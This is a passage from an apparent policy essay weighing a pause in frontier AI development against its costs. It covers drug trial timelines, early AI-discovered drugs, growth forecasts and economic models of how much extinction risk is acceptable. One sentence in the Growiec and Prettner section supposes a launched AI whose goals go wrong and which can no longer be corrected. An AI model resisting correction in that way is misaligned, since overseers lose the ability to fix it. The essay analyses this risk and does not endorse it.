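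Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Experiments on rats predict people's response to osteoporosis drugs so well that 84% of phase III trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But fractures are infrequent, so researchers have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of up to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage trials.

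Some trials can go much faster without advanced AI, and so can regulatory review. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found that medicines against infections took a median of 7.3 years, but the fastest Covid vaccines took only eight months. Governments treated those vaccines as an emergency, and trials produced results quickly because so many people were catching Covid. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the agency's median review time has fallen from almost 27 months before 1992 to about 10 months.

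Ageing is the hardest case, because proving that a drug makes people live longer could take decades. Regulators sometimes accept an earlier sign of benefit, such as denser bones in place of fewer fractures, but Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get that measure accepted. The rejuvenation Bostrom has in mind might be easier to test than a drug that slows ageing. If a treatment made an 80-year-old's heart and memory work like a 40-year-old's, doctors would notice within months, though discovering late side effects would take longer. Nobody yet knows whether such a treatment is possible.

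Suppose AI cut the time before trials from five years to one and shortened trials by 15%, the reduction the drugmaker GSK is aiming for, according to Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*. A new drug would still take about ten years. If trials instead took one year in total, it would take a little over three. So for diseases that researchers have not yet begun to solve, Amodei's timetable is plausible only if trials become several times faster.

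### AI's medical record so far

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. In two large trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% of those taking a placebo. It also beat a rival drug, according to Gardner (2026), *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*.

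However, zasocitinib is not a clear-cut AI success. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics simulations, and their head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". They identified the compound in 2020, so even this successful drug will have taken about seven years to go from identification to approval.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is a clearer example because generative AI found both the target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. Insilico Medicine (2026), which is developing the drug, announced in September that the first phase III patient had received rentosertib. About 320 patients will take part, and the main results are due in late 2029.

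Other AI drugs have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, mentions a candidate for the nerve disease ALS that never got past an early trial. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-enabled programmes with others at similar small companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase I, substantially more than the others, but in phase II the two groups did equally well.

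This suggests that AI has become better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will treat a disease. But if more candidates reach phase II and the same share pass, companies still end up with more drugs. The sample is small, and too few of the drugs have finished phase III to allow a comparison at that stage.

The best evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. The AI sorted scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists spot tumours. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. The AI group also had 12% fewer cancers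 diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes interim results in which AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Researchers enrolled the trial's first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, so they needed almost five years to test a system that already existed. Their main outcome was cancers found between screenings, not deaths.

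### What would continue during a pause

A frontier pause would not stop hospitals from adopting this kind of screening, the FDA from approving zasocitinib, or researchers from finishing the trial of rentosertib. Scientists could also keep discovering drugs with or without existing AI. The world gained 79 new medicines in 2025, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), and very few of them can have owed much to frontier models.

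Existing AI could also speed up trials. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) describes a Tufts University analysis that found AI could take months off recruiting patients, monitoring results and interpreting data. Trials and review take about ten years, so a one-year pause starting now would delay few treatments that patients could otherwise get before the mid-2030s, unless trials became much faster.

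A pause would mainly postpone new ideas that existing systems can't produce, and AI's recent record in mathematics suggests these could be very valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem as one sign that AI is speeding up research. The problem is whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades before OpenAI's AI settled it in 2026. A system with insights of that quality about Alzheimer's disease could be worth more than many small improvements to trials.

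But a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas researchers have to test a drug in patients to learn whether it works. AI's record in mathematics is therefore good evidence that stronger AI would shorten the first step in the table, but weak evidence about the others. Teslo adds that AI needs data from human trials to learn which drugs work, so slow trials also hold back discovery. Companies could collect more of this data during a pause, and stronger systems could use it afterwards.

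Carollo and colleagues also cite AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A pause on general-purpose frontier AI could leave scientists free to build AlphaFold's successors, but a strict limit on computing power, like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, might prevent the largest of them.

### Growth

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through spending. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In the model he uses, the gains reverse if the boom ends. A halt that stopped construction and wiped out the rise in AI shares could therefore lower GDP by about 0.6% and raise unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.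 This loss would be immediate, and in addition to any benefits the halt postponed.

Carollo and colleagues agree that the effect on productivity has been small, and find that most businesses use AI very little or not at all. They expect large and lasting effects later, many of which might not need better models. Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that even if models stopped improving, people were using only a fraction of their existing capabilities. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%. According to TIME, Anthropic estimated a larger gain of 1.8 percentage points a year from the models of the time, if businesses fully adopted them within a decade. Anthropic sells these models, and full adoption in ten years would be quick, so Furman's figure seems safer.

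Forecasts of economic growth under rapid AI progress vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, the median economist expected annual growth of 2.5%. Economists gave a 14% chance that AI would outperform people at many tasks by 2030. If it did, they expected growth to reach 3.5% by 2050. AI experts expected 5.3% in that case, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The survey came before AI research sped up in the summer, so economists might now think rapid progress more likely.

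In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider annual economic growth of 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but point out that people will go on spending money on things AI can't fully produce, and that companies won't invest in output nobody can buy. Even 4.7% annual growth would double the economy in 15 years.

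*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes three futures. In the extreme one, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 than it would be without AI. Growth reaches 15% a year, according to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*, which adds that this probably requires AI that improves itself. If so, the largest economic gains would come from the process that supporters of a pause most want to stop. The model leaves out possible catastrophes, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes.

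The next table shows what a year's delay would cost if the economy grew by 2.5% during the pause and then switched to the faster rate:

| Forecast with faster AI progress | Yearly growth | How much smaller the economy would be afterwards | How much later people would reach a given income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, by 2050 | 3.5% | 1% | 3 months |
| Moll and Imas | 4 to 5% | 1.4 to 2.4% | 4 to 6 months |
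| AI experts, by 2050 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 6 months |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 15% | 11% | 10 months |

A one-year pause delays income gains by less than a year because the economy keeps growing in the meantime. In all but the extreme forecast, the loss is modest, comparable to a mild recession whose effects never fully disappear.

### The cost in lives

Accidents, violence and suicide cause roughly four million of the 62 million deaths each year. That leaves about 58 million from disease, including the diseases of old age.

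In the most hopeful case, a launch would end all these deaths immediately. In a more modest one, it would prevent a tenth of them, beginning ten years later because of the time needed for trials and delivery. If the number of deaths stayed the same from year to year and the launch succeeded, each option would leave the following deaths unprevented:

| Option | All deaths from disease end at launch | A tenth of them end, ten years after launch |
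|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0 | 0 |
| Pacing (6 months) | 29 million | 2.9 million |
| **One-year pause** | **58 million** | **5.8 million** |
| Two-year pause | 116 million | 12 million |
| Conditional moratorium (30 years) | 1.7 billion | 170 million |
| Permanent relinquishment | 58 million every year | 5.8 million every year |

At the shared example's 20% launch risk, the expected losses from a one-year pause would be a fifth smaller. The figures for the longest delays are probably too high, because researchers would find some of the cures without stronger AI.

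As with Barnett's break-even figure, a slow rollout does not reduce the number of lives lost to a year's delay, but it does change who dies. If cures came at once, the lives lost to a one-year pause would be those of people who are about to die, many of them already ill. With a ten-year lag, those people would die with or without a pause. The lives lost to the pause would instead be those of people who would die about eleven years from now, many of whom are healthy today.

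The hopeful case involves ten times as many deaths as the modest case, but more than a thousand times as many lost years of life. In the modest case, a man whom a new drug saves from cancer at 70 might die of heart disease at 82. If each person in that case gained 12 years, a one-year pause would lose about 70 million years of life. If each person in the hopeful case gained the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, the loss would be about 81 billion years.

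In the modest case, governments could offset a one-year pause by shortening drug trials by a year. But they could also shorten trials without a pause, and patients would then get the drugs even sooner, so the reform counts in favour of a pause only if the pause prompts it. Governments couldn't offset a pause this way in the hopeful case, because it involves no trials.

For society, either loss is a postponement, because the cure comes a year later and then saves as many people each year as it would have anyway. Someone who stays healthy until it arrives may lose nothing. But the loss is permanent for a patient who dies during that extra year, as it was for Amodei's father, who died a few years too early to be cured.

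## How much extinction risk the benefits could justify

A pause would postpone higher incomes and longer lives. To weigh these against a chance that everyone dies, economists measure all three in the same unit, usually by asking how much consumption people would give up to stay alive. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied this method to AI.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from the value Americans put on their own safety, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. Someone with these values would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year.

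Jones then supposes that each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of extinction. At first this is a good bargain, since they gain 10% and the risk costs them the equivalent of 6%. But in this model, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, people value safety more as they get richer. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the risk then costs as much as the growth is worth. In general, they should stop when

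value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = *g* / *δ*

where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

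The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk. A 2% risk, instead of 1%, is as bad for people as losing 12% of their consumption from the start, and they shouldn't use the AI at all, even with log utility.

### One launch, worked through

Jones's second model fits a launch better, because people face the whole risk at once. With *γ* = 2, a year's well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. (The 7 makes a year of life worth six years' consumption today.) Jones discounts future well-being at a rate *r* of 2% a year, half of which reflects a 1% yearly death rate. Adding up all future years gives

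*U* = 7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*)

Without AI, growth is 2% and *U* is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, growth is 10% and *U* is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. A launch is worthwhile if the chance of surviving it, multiplied by 341.7, is more than 325. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Unlimited wealth would raise *U* only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Longer lives make far more difference. If AI also halved the death rate, *r* would fall to 1.5%, *U* would rise to 458, and people should accept a risk of up to 29%. A person who already has three televisions gains little from a fourth, but in this model an extra year of good life is worth as much as any other, apart from the discount for its coming later. (Bostrom's later models let added years lose some of their value, which would lower the figure.)

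| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* close to 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Growth of 10% is a generous assumption. At 4.5%, the middle of the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, the acceptable risk with *γ* = 2 and no change in death rates falls from 4.9% to 2.9%.

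Like Bostrom, Jones thinks poorer people have reason to accept bigger gambles. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of 10%, and someone who consumes twice the average only 2.4%. But this assumes everyone's income grows at the same rate. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) considers households that own little of the capital behind AI and could lose income when AI displaces them. These households may want to veto AI development even when society as a whole would gain.

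### Why another model allows almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question and find a much lower acceptable risk. Their main case assumes that *γ* is 1.5, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and the discount rate is 3%. Under these assumptions, they conclude that society should accept a risk of at most 0.28%. With *γ* = 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

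Most of the gap comes from how they value being alive. Jones sets that value to match what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner assume that life has zero value at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Even enormous wealth then can't compensate for much risk of death.

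If we keep Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions but use Jones's figure of six, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Their starting point is also hard to defend as a measure of subsistence. Jones notes that Americans live about 50 times as well as people in the least developed countries. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, Growiec and Prettner's formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9%.

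Valuing a year of life at 430 years' consumption would put it at about $17 million for an American, far more than people's behaviour suggests. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence about what risk people would accept. But the model also leaves out longer lives. And Growiec and Prettner are right that a launch could lead to extinction much later, if a system that began with good goals could not be corrected when those goals went wrong.

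### Now, later or never

Jones's 29%, like Bostrom's 97%, comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. It therefore doesn't show that launching at the shared example's risk of 20% would be better than waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower.

The next table adds that choice, using Jones's values and the 10% yearly fall in risk from the shared example. It sets the value of never launching at 100.

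| Option | Log utility, 10% growth | *γ* = 2, 10% growth | *γ* = 2, 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 126 | 84 | 113 |
| Pacing (6 months) | 127 | 85 | 114 |
| Pause (2 years) | 130 | 88 | 117 |
| Conditional moratorium (30 years) | 130 | 101 | 120 |
| Permanent relinquishment | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *Best wait* | *12 years* | *31 years* | *14 years* |

A two-year pause beats launching now in every column, including the log-utility column. If AI brought only wealth and *γ* were 2, even relinquishment would beat launching now, and the best possible launch would be only slightly better than never launching.

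The moratorium does better here than it did for people alive today because Jones counts people born later too. The table also leaves out background risk. With log utility and a halved death rate, the moratorium does worse than launching now, although the best wait is still about seven years.

Once AI is safe to launch, waiting another year loses about 0.2% of the launch's value if AI brings only wealth (with *γ* = 2), and about 0.65% if it also halves the death rate. The second figure is close to Barnett's break-even of 0.75 percentage points, though he reached his by counting only deaths. On either method, longer life is a stronger reason to hurry than economic growth.

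Jones finds that caring more about future generations can make people accept more risk. With a very low discount rate and a halved death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. Those generations could have the same long lives if people launched AI a few decades later at a much lower risk, so this finding need not contradict the case for a long delay in *Astronomical Waste*.

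### Can money replace time?

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, to which Americans responded in 2020 by limiting economic activity, giving up nearly 4% of GDP. The disease killed roughly 0.3% of those it infected, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

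The comparison is only suggestive, because the pandemic was short and, as Jones says, nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. A second argument doesn't depend on that comparison. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

How much to spend also depends on how far spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

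Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. It was zero in a third of runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures count only people alive today. Giving modest weight to a future generation raises the average to 18.4%.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said 1% of American GDP was more than $310 billion a year and the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That conclusion seems safe, even though the exact percentages depend on guesses about how well the spending would work.

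But more money would not make a pause unnecessary. With the shared example's 20% risk, Jones's main case would call for spending about 46% of GDP a year, more than any government could plausibly raise for one purpose. The risk would still be above 10%, because spending can remove at most half of it. In the shared example, waiting six and a half years would achieve the same reduction.

Safety research also takes time, however well funded it is. In the scenario Gan models, researchers must halve the danger almost six times to keep it below a monthly limit. Even if a company used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole process would take about 17 months. One policy Gan considers reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

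Money and time are partly complements, because a well-funded pause could achieve more per month, and partly substitutes, because a longer pause would need less spending each year. Jones treats the two as compatible, and his August 2025 slides list both slowing down and investing in safety research among possible ways to reduce the risk.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments have good reason to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

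They propose measures, such as better detection of new diseases and more AI safety research, that would cost at most $400 billion in total. They assume these would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. On average, that would save 181,500 American lives. Valuing each at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and discounting by 7% a year for ten years, they get a benefit of $646 billion. About 80% of it would go to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

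The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, but the method gives a useful test for a pause. In the shared example, the first year of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 1.9 percentage points, which would save about 6.3 million American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $44 trillion, more than a year of American GDP. A one-year pause would easily pass the test if its only cost were lost income.

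However, the same analysis must also count the patients who would die waiting for a cure, using the same value per life. If superintelligence would prevent most deaths, the analysis weighs lives against lives, much as Barnett's does.

Shulman and Thornley say that democratic governments can't impose extreme costs on their citizens for tiny reductions in risk, such as by paying researchers not to develop even slightly dangerous technologies. Their approach supports a pause while it removes a lot of danger, but not one that continues for decades to remove the last fraction of a percentage point of risk.

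### From a dangerous job to everyone's death

All of these calculations, apart from Growiec and Prettner's, depend on the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate largely from the extra pay people receive for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $10 million and one of them dies on average, although none of them has agreed to die for that amount.

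According to *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, this value is a local measure that holds only for small changes in risk, and people would pay much more to avoid a high chance of death. But they can't pay more than they have. At six years' consumption per year of life, simple multiplication values avoiding a 20% risk of death at 120% of a person's lifetime consumption. In Jones's model with *γ* = 2 and no growth, the same person would give up 55%. For a 1% risk, the two methods nearly agree, at 6% and 5.7%.

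A launch raises the different question of how much people would have to receive to accept the risk. In the same model with log utility, becoming 4.5 times as rich for life would make up for a one-in-five chance of dying now. With *γ* = 2, no amount of money would be enough. Most people would probably refuse the first bargain, which is a reason to distrust log utility. But nobody has observed enough choices of this kind to settle the matter.

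The values also depend on what people can afford. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* (2020) notes that poor people may accept dangerous work for little pay out of necessity rather than choice. Their willingness to take risks for little money doesn't show that they would mind extinction less.

Some writers have instead assigned a lower value to each life when the risk is very small. The American judge Richard Posner used $50,000 a life when considering whether a particle accelerator might destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life doesn't become less valuable because it is less likely to end, and uses $5 million. The objection is fair, and the higher figure makes the estimated damage a hundred times larger.

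Another problem is that a launch exposes everyone to the same risk together. Jones, like Bostrom, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but he acknowledges that many people disagree. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the gamble is at least as bad as the certain loss. One reason, given by Growiec and Prettner (2025) in *The Paradox of Doom*, is that nothing can make up for extinction, whereas new births can make up for individual deaths, at least for the population as a whole.

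Evolution may have given people a similar instinct. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* (2025) shows that natural selection can favour treating shared dangers as worse than equally deadly individual ones. This helps explain the instinct but doesn't show that it is right. If extinction is twice as bad as the separate deaths of everyone alive, the acceptable risks in Jones's model halve, so 29% becomes 14.5%. Launching at a 20% risk would then be worse than never launching.

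### Who is doing the valuing

These models leave out several harms that could change the answer, including lasting tyranny and the suffering of digital minds. They also assume a single decision-maker who wants what is best for society. Growiec and Prettner think the real decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company executives, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk and who may feel forced by their rivals to gamble.

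Jones suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. Suppose an executive has log utility and the public has a *γ* of 2. Both expect AI to bring 10% growth but not longer lives, and put the risk of extinction at 20%. If AI had to be launched now or never, the executive would launch it, while the public would refuse because it would accept only a risk below 5%.
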